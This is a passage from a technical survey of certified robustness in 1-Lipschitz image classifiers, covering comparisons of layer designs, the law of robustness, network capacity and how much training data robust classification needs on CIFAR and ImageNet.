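The loss can also make training inefficient. At each step, the original GloRo loss increases the margin over only the highest-scoring competing class. Hu and colleagues found that, during the first hundred epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, this class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Training against one class could therefore undo progress against another. Their EMMA loss increases the margins over all competing classes at once. With LiResNet, it raised CRA by 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet but by only 0.1 on CIFAR-10,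 relative to a stronger variant of the GloRo loss.

### Seven designs with the same training time

Published networks differ in size, loss and training length, so their results say little about which layer trains best. Prach and colleagues put seven designs into the same plain convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimizer, and gave each the same time on one A100 processor. They tested four sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and chose the learning rate and weight decay for each setting from 16 trial runs. The table shows the highest CRA at 36/255 that each design reached at any size after 24 hours, with the clean accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 network:

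| Design | Start of training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 CRA | CIFAR-100 CRA | Tiny ImageNet CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Built-in skip connection | 76.9 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 |
| CPL | Built-in skip connection | 76.8 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 |
| SLL | Built-in skip connection | 75.3 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 |
| LOT | Identity | 76.6 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 |
| AOL | Identity | 73.7 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 |
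| BCOP | Neither | 74.6 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 |
| Cayley | Neither | 74.2 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 |

CRA on CIFAR-10 differs by 5.2 points between the best and worst designs. Prach and colleagues found no sign that AOL, CPL and SLL did worse because they can shrink gradients. Slow layers weren't at a clear disadvantage either, since SOC and LOT did well despite completing fewer epochs. They found that layers with a built-in skip connection generally did best, followed by layers that start as the identity, though SLL is a partial exception.

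They suspect that MaxMin is responsible, because it reduces the variance of the signals when the layers between the activations are far from the identity. Suppose the two values in a pair vary independently across images, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After MaxMin, the larger value has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. The total squared length is unchanged, but part of it now comes from the mean, which is the same for every image and can't help tell classes apart. The next MaxMin removes no more variance if the layer before it is the identity, because the pairs stay sorted, but it can remove more if that layer mixes the channels. A network can therefore preserve every gradient's length and still start training with poorly separated images.

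### Seven designs with the same recipe

Lai and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger recipe. They kept LiResNet's overall architecture, their own logit annealing loss and the generated data, and replaced only the main convolutional layers. "Norm penalty" is LiResNet's original way of limiting the norm through the loss. CRA is again at 36/255:

| Design | Main layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 CRA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 CRA |
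|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6 | 78.2 | 60.9 | 48.9 |
| Norm penalty | 12 | 83M | 86.7 | 78.1 | 61.1 | 48.9 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7 | 77.7 | 61.1 | 48.7 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 47.4 |
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7 | 76.4 | 59.4 | 47.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the layer types differ by at most 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.9 points in CRA. These ranges overstate the effect of the formulas, because the LOT, Cayley and Cholesky networks had fewer layers. The best CRA is 14.7 points below the clean accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18, which was trained without generated data. Choosing a different layer type from this list would therefore change that gap by about an eighth at most.

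The order also depends on the recipe. Cayley came last on CIFAR-10 in the 24-hour comparison and LOT came third, but here Cayley beats LOT by 1.3 points. SLL's results vary even more. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into a LiResNet architecture in 2023, they reached 59.5% CRA on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.9% for the group's own layers. In the newer comparison, SLL trails those layers by only 1.3 points. A formula that was inherently much easier to train should keep its advantage when the recipe changes.

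Generated data alone doesn't explain why the orthogonal layers score so similarly. Lai and colleagues also trained LipConvnets on CIFAR-100 without generated data, and SOC, LOT and BRO differed by 0.8 to 1.3 points of certified robust accuracy (CRA) at each of three widths.

These results make it unlikely that any particular way of enforcing the limit causes most of the gap. The norm penalty doesn't force the layers to be orthogonal, yet it matches SOC. The comparison can't rule out causes that all seven designs share, such as the Lipschitz limit itself, the loss, the surrounding architecture or the length of training.

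### The cost of a training run

A network can also be less accurate because a full training run takes too much compute. A schedule as long as the 2,200 epochs of Chiron and colleagues increases the compute needed for every experiment, though the network may not have needed that many epochs.

Each epoch can be slow as well. Singla and Feizi needed 31 seconds per epoch for LipConvnet-5 and 156 for LipConvnet-40, so the full 200 epochs of LipConvnet-40 took almost nine hours. Much of that time went into computing the weight gradient separately for every term of SOC's series. They replaced these calculations with a single approximate one, which cut LipConvnet-40's time to 106 seconds per epoch. In networks with 15 or more layers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than 0.4 points, so training doesn't seem to need a very precise gradient.

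When training resources are fixed, networks that need more computation lose accuracy. In the 24-hour comparison on CIFAR-100, the largest SOC network reached a CRA of 33.5%, below the second-largest network's 34.9%, because it completed fewer epochs. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. On ImageNet, which has larger images, Hu and colleagues couldn't train the orthogonal designs of 2023 to convergence with the resources they had.

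Number formats also increase the computing resources that training needs. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16 on ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues had to train it with 32-bit numbers when they compared it with LipNeXt. BRONet uses complex numbers, each of which takes about as many resources as a 64-bit number. LipNeXt avoids both the overflow and the complex numbers.

The two safeguards in LipNeXt's optimizer, the return to exact orthogonality and Lookahead, help about as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, removing the return to orthogonality lowers CRA at 36/255 from 44.1% to 43.3%, and removing Lookahead lowers it to 43.5%, while clean accuracy changes by at most 0.2 points. The largest effect on CRA is 1.6 points, at 72/255 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues report no run of the same network with matrices learned through a formula such as the Cayley transform, so the benefit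 of the optimizer as a whole is unmeasured.

### How much of the gap was due to training?

Better training has removed a substantial part of the gap on CIFAR-10. CRA at 36/255 rose 19.6 points, from 53.6% for the spectrally normalized network of 2019 to 73.2% for LipNeXt trained without generated data. Orthogonal layers added 4.6 points, the residual form 2.6, and LipNeXt's two safeguards 0.9 and 0.8. Together these come to about 9 points, nearly half of the gain, but this is a rough estimate because the experiments used different networks and a change that helps one may help another less. Larger networks and better losses also contributed.

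Training difficulty probably explains much less of the remaining 19.8 points. The small AOC network tuned for accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that gradient descent can bring orthogonal layers close to the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy when the loss requires little margin. Training for larger margins can also succeed, at least in shallow networks, since the small network of Béthune and colleagues certified most of its randomly labelled training images. Training can therefore find solutions that fit the training images with useful margins, and the harder problem on CIFAR is finding one that also works on new images.

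Poor optimization could still matter more on ImageNet. Even an AOC network tuned only for accuracy has an accuracy gap there, which could come from incomplete training, the architecture, or too few parameters.

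## Are these networks too small?

A network with too few parameters underfits, meaning it does poorly even on its training images, however long it trains. If underfitting explains the accuracy gap of 1-Lipschitz networks, larger ones should narrow it. If the networks already fit their training images and fail only on new ones, extra parameters may not help.

Researchers disagree about whether these networks are too small. Hu and colleagues suggested in their 2023 LiResNet paper that a lack of capacity (the range of functions that a network can represent) may be one reason for low certified accuracy. In the 2026 LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues wrote more firmly that such networks often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100. But Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that capacity is not the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10. Much of the disagreement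 comes from the choice of dataset. Networks of the usual size can fit the CIFAR-10 training images with wide margins, while certified accuracy on ImageNet still rises with network size.

### The law of robustness

One theoretical argument for larger networks, which Hu and colleagues took from work by Leino, is that certifying a boundary tightly can take more capacity than drawing it. The certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the scores change at the maximum permitted rate all the way there. If the boundary is a square corner, two straight pieces are enough to draw it, but the points at a fixed distance outside the corner form an arc, and a network made of linear pieces needs many of them to follow an arc.

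The other argument is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021. Fitting n data points takes roughly n parameters, because each point adds one equation to satisfy. According to the law, fitting noisy data *smoothly* takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input values.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) restate the law in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. The labels consist of a true value plus noise of variance σ², and f is any function from a class with p parameters. If f has a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε on the training data, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

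L ≥ C · ε · √(nd/p),

where C is a constant and logarithmic factors are left out. An error below σ² means that f has fitted part of the noise. Keeping L constant as the dataset grows therefore requires p to grow in proportion to n·d.

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that an L-Lipschitz function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, with typical deviations of about L/√d. The function fits noise only if these deviations match the random errors in the labels. For a single function chosen in advance, the probability of a sufficient match over n points is about exp(−ndε²/L²), ignoring constants. A class with p parameters effectively contains about exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about ndε²/L². Solving this for L gives the law.

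CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n·d is about 1.5 × 10⁸. ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.3 million images with 150,528 values each, so n·d is about 1.9 × 10¹¹. The LipNeXt with 256 million parameters exceeds the CIFAR-10 figure by two thirds. The largest LipNeXt for ImageNet has two billion parameters, about 1% of the ImageNet figure.

### Why n·d is not a threshold

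The law concerns only functions that fit noise, so these two products aren't minimum sizes for every robust network. A network that ignored mislabelled images could be smooth and accurate with far fewer parameters. Reaching these sizes also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the law gives only a necessary condition. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a model built on random features that stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

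The constants matter too. Peter proves a version in which all of them are explicit:

L ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)).

Here Q is p multiplied by a logarithmic factor, plus a small term, and c measures how far the inputs depart from ideal concentration. With c = 1 and ε at its maximum of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 on CIFAR-10 requires a Q of only about 590. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the real requirement may be far higher, but the theorem does not prove that it is near 1.5 × 10⁸.

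Converting units also lowers the required p. The law assumes inputs with a typical length of about 1, but a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a typical length of about 14 after the average colour is subtracted. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in pixel values is therefore about 14-Lipschitz in the law's units. The required p is inversely proportional to the square of L, so it drops by a factor of about 200, to less than a million.

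Photographs also fit the isoperimetry assumption badly. If CIFAR-10 images varied equally in all 3,072 directions, any 16 perpendicular directions would account for 0.5% of the variance. Prach and Lampert found that the 16 directions with the most variance account for 72%. A Lipschitz function that depends on those directions can vary much more from image to image than it could under isoperimetry, which makes noise easier to fit.

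The random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues is close to a direct test, because random labels are pure noise. Their network had about 4.3 million weights, one thirty-sixth of n·d for CIFAR-100, yet it certified 91% of the training images at a radius of 36/255.

### What later versions of the law add

Wu and colleagues removed the isoperimetry assumption and required only that the inputs lie within a bounded region. The bound then weakens to ε·√(n/p), so about n parameters may be enough (50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 million for ImageNet). The weaker lower bound doesn't prove that so few suffice, but they note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly in practice, and that 10 to 100 million are enough for ImageNet.

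They also proved that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), whatever the network's size. For CIFAR-10 this factor is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004, so the limit has no practical effect on image datasets.

Both of these laws concern regression, where the function predicts a number. For classifiers, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the scale of the scores, with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier's error rate on the training data is lower by ε than the lowest rate that any classifier in its class can achieve on new data. They prove that, for isoperimetric inputs and large d, its average distance is then at most about

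(1/ε) · √(p/(nd)),

up to constants. With p close to n, the average distance can't exceed roughly 1/√d, which is tiny for images. A distance that doesn't shrink as d grows again needs p to be of order n·d. This bound relies on mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions. Without them, von Berg and colleagues obtain p/(n√d), and the requirement falls to n·√d, about 2.8 million for CIFAR-10.

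Another version of their theorem applies directly to Lipschitz networks. It limits the average size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant, and in a two-class network this ratio is the certified radius. A network that fits noisy labels with too few parameters must therefore have a small average certified radius.

Von Berg and colleagues trained dense and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy, then used attacks to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off. None of these networks had a Lipschitz constraint, and the dense ones reached only about 50% test accuracy, so the results are weak evidence of how large a certified network should be.

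An ImageNet classifier also has a thousand outputs instead of one. For K outputs, Peter proves a bound on the Lipschitz constant that is weaker by a factor of √K, which divides the required p by K. For ImageNet, p falls from 1.9 × 10¹¹ to 1.9 × 10⁸, a tenth the size of the largest LipNeXt. The reduction disappears if label noise doesn't depend on the image. ImageNet's labelling errors probably do depend on the image, since people are more likely to confuse two similar breeds of dog than a dog and a ship.

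The theory gives a plausible reason why robust networks would need more parameters, but its estimates for one dataset range from 50,000 to 150 million, so only experiments can show whether current networks are too small.

### Fitting CIFAR-10 at radius 1

Prach and Lampert tested capacity by trying to overfit the CIFAR-10 training set with two 1-Lipschitz networks, a convolutional network with CPL layers and an eight-layer dense network with AOL layers. They switched off data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and partial blanking), so every epoch used the same 50,000 images. They trained for 3,000 epochs and set the offset in the loss to √2, the margin needed to certify a radius of 1.

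Both networks fitted the training images robustly, and the dense one certified almost all of them even at radius 1. On test images, CRA was much lower at every radius. This is robust overfitting. The network has enough capacity to separate the training images by a wide margin, but the function it learns doesn't generalize to new images. The result also conflicts with the capacity argument behind logit annealing, that a 1-Lipschitz network can't give every training image a large margin.

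The dense network wasn't unusually large. Prach and Lampert's dense CIFAR-10 networks were 3,072 neurons wide, so eight layers have about 70 million weights, which is close to the number in the smaller LipNeXt and about half of n·d.

However, training needs to be long. Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to take many epochs, so a network trained on a normal schedule may appear to lack capacity when it hasn't finished fitting.

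Ordinary training uses augmentation, which makes the images harder to memorize. With augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz CPL network had a certified accuracy of 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images at radius 36/255. The network was 7 points short of a perfect score on the training images, but its accuracy fell by another 31 points on the test images, so underfitting was a small part of the problem even in this more realistic setting.

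Prach and Lampert conclude only that their networks have enough capacity for 50,000 images. They write that this doesn't show the networks could robustly fit the whole distribution the images come from. They expect larger networks to help once the training set is a few orders of magnitude larger.

### Larger networks on small datasets

If capacity isn't the bottleneck on CIFAR-10, adding parameters should do little for certified accuracy there. Hu and colleagues report that increasing LiResNet from 5 to 49 million parameters raised its CRA at 36/255 by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. These gains are modest for ten times the parameters, and architecture mattered more. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 5-million-parameter LiResNet reached 29.0%, while the largest SLL network, with at least 236 million parameters, reached 23.2%.

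The results for LipNeXt show where making a network larger stops improving accuracy. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Hu and colleagues doubled LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 2,048, which raised the number of parameters from 64 million to 256 million. None of these networks was trained on generated data.

| Dataset | Clean | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
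|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |

On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified robust accuracy (CRA) at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. If the network had simply been too small, both should have improved. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to robust overfitting on a small dataset. When they added generated data, larger networks raised CRA again.

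The explanation fits the experiment of Prach and Lampert, but the number of images can't be the only factor. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images and the same n·d, yet CRA rose there at every radius. Separating a hundred classes probably takes more capacity than separating ten, which leaves a network of a given size with less capacity for memorizing. A shift in the balance between accuracy and margin could also have contributed, since a looser loss likewise raises clean accuracy and lowers CRA at large radii. Measuring CRA on the training images would distinguish the two explanations, because overfitting would raise it while a shift towards smaller margins would not.

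### Width and depth on ImageNet

To study size in more detail, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes for a radius of 1. They varied the width at a fixed depth of 32 blocks, and the depth at a fixed width of 2,048 channels. Each block contains two trainable square matrices, so a network has about 2 × depth × width² parameters. This number doubles from each row of the table to the next. The two series share the network in the middle row.

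| Parameters | Width (depth 32) | Clean | CRA | Depth (width 2,048) | Clean | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 128M | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 256M | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 512M | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Each time the parameters are doubled by widening the network, clean accuracy rises by 2.3 to 3.2 points and CRA by 1.6 to 2.0 points, and the CRA gains show no sign of slowing. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the larger network lost CRA at a radius less than half the one used here.

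Adding depth helps less. Clean accuracy rises from 30.7% to 47.5% as the network grows from 8 to 128 blocks, but certified robust accuracy (CRA) levels off near 27% after 64 blocks. Extra depth can add parameters without adding much usable capacity, perhaps because very deep networks are harder to train.

The 8-block network's clean accuracy of 30.7% may be an error, because the network certifies 73% of the images it classifies correctly, whereas every other network in the study certifies between 56% and 58%. The jump of 12.8 points to the next row may therefore be smaller than it looks.

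The plateau is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues separately compared five network shapes with about a billion parameters each, including another network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels. That network reached 50.1% clean accuracy and 28.9% CRA, about two points above the CRA in the table. If the table used that figure, CRA would still be rising at 128 blocks. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 400 classes have 20,000 test images and the standard error is about 0.3 points.

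At this size, the balance between depth and width matters little. CRA stayed between 28.6% and 30.0% across networks ranging from 8 very wide blocks to 128 narrower ones, and was highest at 32 blocks. The number of parameters is therefore a reasonable guide to LipNeXt's performance on ImageNet, unless the network is extremely deep or shallow.

### How far would size close the ImageNet gap?

On all thousand ImageNet classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised CRA by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and by 1.3 points at radius 1. Clean accuracy rose by 1.1 and 0.8 points, respectively. These gains are smaller than those on 400 classes but well above the sampling error of about 0.2 points. The larger network took twice as long per epoch on the same hardware.

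Rising test accuracy doesn't prove that the smaller networks underfit, because a larger network can generalize better even if both fit the training set equally well. CRA on the ImageNet training images would be direct evidence, but Hu and colleagues report results only for test images. No experiment like Prach and Lampert's shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can fit ImageNet's training set with useful margins.

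The AOC network tuned for accuracy is far smaller than LipNeXt but has higher clean accuracy, so a shortage of parameters can't by itself explain LipNeXt's low clean accuracy. If size does limit these networks, it limits how many images they can classify correctly with a margin to spare.

The gain from doubling the parameters is also small compared with the gap. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt trails ConvNeXt-Base by 27.1 points in clean accuracy. If every doubling added 1.1 points, closing that gap would take about 25 more doublings, or some 30 million times as many parameters. One doubling is too little evidence for a forecast, but it suggests that size alone will not close the gap at any practical scale.

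## Does robust classification need more data?

On CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz networks can certify almost all of their training images but far fewer test images. More training data is the usual remedy for a network that fits its training set but doesn't generalize. It can work here only if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and some researchers have argued that accuracy and robustness conflict.

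### An artificial task with an unavoidable trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a task in which no amount of data gives a classifier both robustness and high accuracy. Every input has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Another d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small number such as 3/√d. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but averaging all d of them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

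An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can shift the means of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, the values they would have for the opposite label. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so this takes a change of only 0.06 per feature, which barely affects the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the average of the weak features falls below 1%.

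Tsipras and colleagues proved that every very accurate classifier has this weakness. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier must often follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one. An attacker can create that contradiction by reversing the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct. The result is indistinguishable from an ordinary input with the opposite label and a misleading strong feature, so a classifier that classifies those ordinary inputs correctly must misclassify the attacked one. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. For example, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

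The example depends on the ℓ∞ norm. Changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 6, three times the length needed to change the strong feature from 1 to −1. Against a Euclidean attack of size 36/255, the average of the weak features would still give the right label about 99.8% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a trade-off for Euclidean robustness, which is the kind most 1-Lipschitz networks certify.

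*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, arguing that the attacker in this task doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. If an input with label +1 has a misleading strong feature and the attacker reverses the weak features, all the evidence points to −1, so −1 is the better answer.

### Does a robust classifier exist for photographs?

Human vision suggests that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Prach and Lampert point out that people labeled these datasets and that small perturbations don't affect what people see. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by noting that people are less accurate than neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision is therefore good evidence that high robust accuracy is possible, but not that it can equal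 the best clean accuracy.

The distances between images provide evidence that doesn't depend on people. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images from different classes. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value. The usual ℓ∞ attack changes each value by at most 0.031, about a seventh of that. The other datasets also had well-separated classes after the researchers set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

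When classes are separated in this way, a robust classifier exists. Let 2r be the smallest distance between two classes. An input's distance to a class is its distance to the nearest member of that class, and the classifier chooses the class with the smallest distance. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from the correct class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation shorter than r changes each distance by less than r, so the distance to the correct class stays below r and the others stay above it. Each distance is also a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, so a Lipschitz limit doesn't rule out this classifier.

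These ℓ∞ measurements don't quite guarantee a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (0.141). If two images differ by 0.212 in one colour value, their Euclidean distance is at least 0.212, which guarantees a radius of only 0.106. But Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) measured Euclidean distances directly in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, and found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of another class. Half of that distance is 2.29, about 16 times 36/255.

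*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) computes a lower bound on the robust error of any classifier on pairs of classes, using 2,000 training images from each class. According to Yang and colleagues, such studies find a minimum error of zero for typical perturbation sizes. At larger perturbations, robustly trained networks had higher error than the bound, so overlap between the classes can't fully explain their errors.

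All these measurements concern a finite set of images, which a classifier can separate by memorizing it. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs a two-layer network that certifies 100% of any separated dataset against ℓ∞ attacks. The network needs one hidden neuron per image and amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. A new picture of a cat may be far from every stored dog but even farther from every stored cat, and the classifier would then mislabel it. Huster and colleagues warn that their own construction would probably generalize poorly too.

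Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images and 83.5% of the test images. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped somewhat. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. These networks have no certificates, but like the 1-Lipschitz networks, they are much less robust on new images than on their training images.

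### Easy to classify, hard to classify robustly

A robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. Prach and Lampert prove this in their "No Free Robustness" theorem. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of two-class tasks. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, but no learning algorithm reaches 51% robust accuracy on average over the family.

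Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. The first d − 1 features are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they specify one corner of a cube with 2^(d−1) corners. A rule φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every corner. The last feature equals δ·φ, where δ is a small positive number, so its sign is the label. Each possible φ defines one task in the family.

The proof takes the three properties in turn.

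1. A robust classifier exists. It rounds each of the first d − 1 features to +1 or −1 and looks up φ for that corner. A perturbation smaller than 1 can't change the sign of any of these features, so it can't change the prediction.
2. An accurate classifier is easy to learn. The sign of the last feature is always the label, whatever φ is.
3. A robust classifier is impossible to learn. An attacker can set the last feature to zero with a perturbation of size δ, which leaves only the corner. If the corner occurred in the training data, assume that the learner remembers its label. If it didn't, the training data reveal nothing about its label, because every labelling is equally likely, and the learner is wrong half of the time. The n examples cover at most a share n/2^(d−1) of the corners, so the average error under attack is at least ½ − n/2^d. The choice of d makes n/2^d at most 1/128, and the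 error is therefore above 49%.

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction needs only 23 features. The cube then has about 4.2 million corners, and the training data cover at most 1.2% of them. Each extra feature doubles the number of corners, so the data needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

Prach and Lampert compare this with an earlier result by Schmidt and colleagues for a task with normally distributed data. One example is enough for an accurate classifier in that task, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of d. The difference is far larger in the cube example.

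They also prove that exponentially many examples are enough if all features lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ. The classes must then be at least 2δ apart. The space can be divided into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of length δ. If a training example is in the same box as a test image, the two are at most δ apart and have the same label, and a nearest-neighbour classifier stays correct on that image under perturbations smaller than δ/2. With 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, at least 99% of test images share a box with a training example. For CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255, that number of training examples has more than 4,600 digits.

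Neither bound predicts how much data is needed to classify photographs robustly. The theorem averages over all labellings of the corners, almost all of which are as random as coin flips, while classes of photographs have far more structure. The theorem does show that a robust classifier can be hard to learn even when one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn.

### Doubling the training set

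To see how much data matters for real images, Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They used proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets, so every network received the same total compute. Each doubling of the training set raised CRA at 36/255 by about 5 points.

More compute on a fixed training set also helped, but much less than adding data, and the benefit levelled off. Architecture mattered little. After long training, a dense network and a convolutional network reached similar CRA, although convolutions normally give a large advantage on images.

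The same experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggests that CRA follows an S-shaped curve. With very little data it stays near the accuracy of random guessing, as on CIFAR-100. It then rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images and flattens again as it approaches 100%, as on MNIST. CIFAR-10 is on the steep part of the curve, where more data is most useful.

The convolutional 1-Lipschitz network certifies 62% of the test images at a radius of 36/255, about 31 points below the clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18. If each doubling of the data kept adding 5 points, closing that gap would take about six doublings, or more than 3 million labelled photographs. It would take more if the gains shrank.

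Prach and Lampert offer two tentative explanations for the logarithm. In one, the prediction for a test image depends only on a few of the most similar training images. The chance that the n-th training image is among them is then proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances over the first n images grows roughly as the logarithm of n.

Their other explanation concerns the distance to the nearest training image. With n training images, this distance should shrink as n^(−1/d*), where d* is the effective number of dimensions in which images vary. They estimate d* at about 28 on CIFAR-10, so doubling the training set brings the nearest neighbour only about 2.4% closer. Bringing typical neighbours within a distance of 1 would take at least 10³¹ images, so a nearest-neighbour classifier is not a practical way to achieve robustness.

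### Accurate features that are too small to be robust

The cube has a tiny feature that reveals the label and large features whose link to the label is hard to learn. Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10 using principal components. These are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them. For each experiment, they kept only some components of every image, turned the result back into an image, and trained both an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on it. CRA in the table is at 36/255, and all figures are percentages:

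| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, training CRA | 1-Lipschitz network, test CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3072 hold 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies only 9% of the images, even in training. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of the variance but allow 39% ordinary accuracy, about four times the rate of random guessing.

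The first 16 components behave like the corners of the cube. An ordinary network fits 99% of the training images with them but classifies only 43% of the test images correctly. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without data augmentation certified 97% of its training images using these components alone. Large features make robust memorization easy, but these 16 are weak predictors of a new image's class.

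Keeping both groups and removing components 17 to 512 gives the closest match to the theorem. Ordinary accuracy is 86%, but test CRA is only 35%. Adding the small components to the first 16 raises ordinary accuracy by 43 points and CRA by 4.

The full images are less extreme than this because they also contain the middle components. With the first 512 components, an ordinary network reaches 91%, only 3 points less than with all of them. The small features are therefore sufficient for high accuracy but not necessary. Removing them also barely changes CRA, which stays 30 points below ordinary accuracy, so most of that gap must come from how the two networks use the larger components.

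Robust fitting may still be possible in components with small variance. A CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14 after the average colour is subtracted, so the 2% of the variance in components 513 to 3072 corresponds to a length of about 2. Two typical images are about 2.8 apart in these components, which leaves room for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The differences between classes may account for only a small part of that distance. In the last 1,024 components, however, the typical length is about 0.2, and a perturbation of 36/255 can erase most of it.

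### Adding generated images

Collecting millions of labelled photographs takes a lot of work, so researchers generate training images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. The clearest measurement of their effect on a current 1-Lipschitz network comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images. The generated images raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and CRA at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%.

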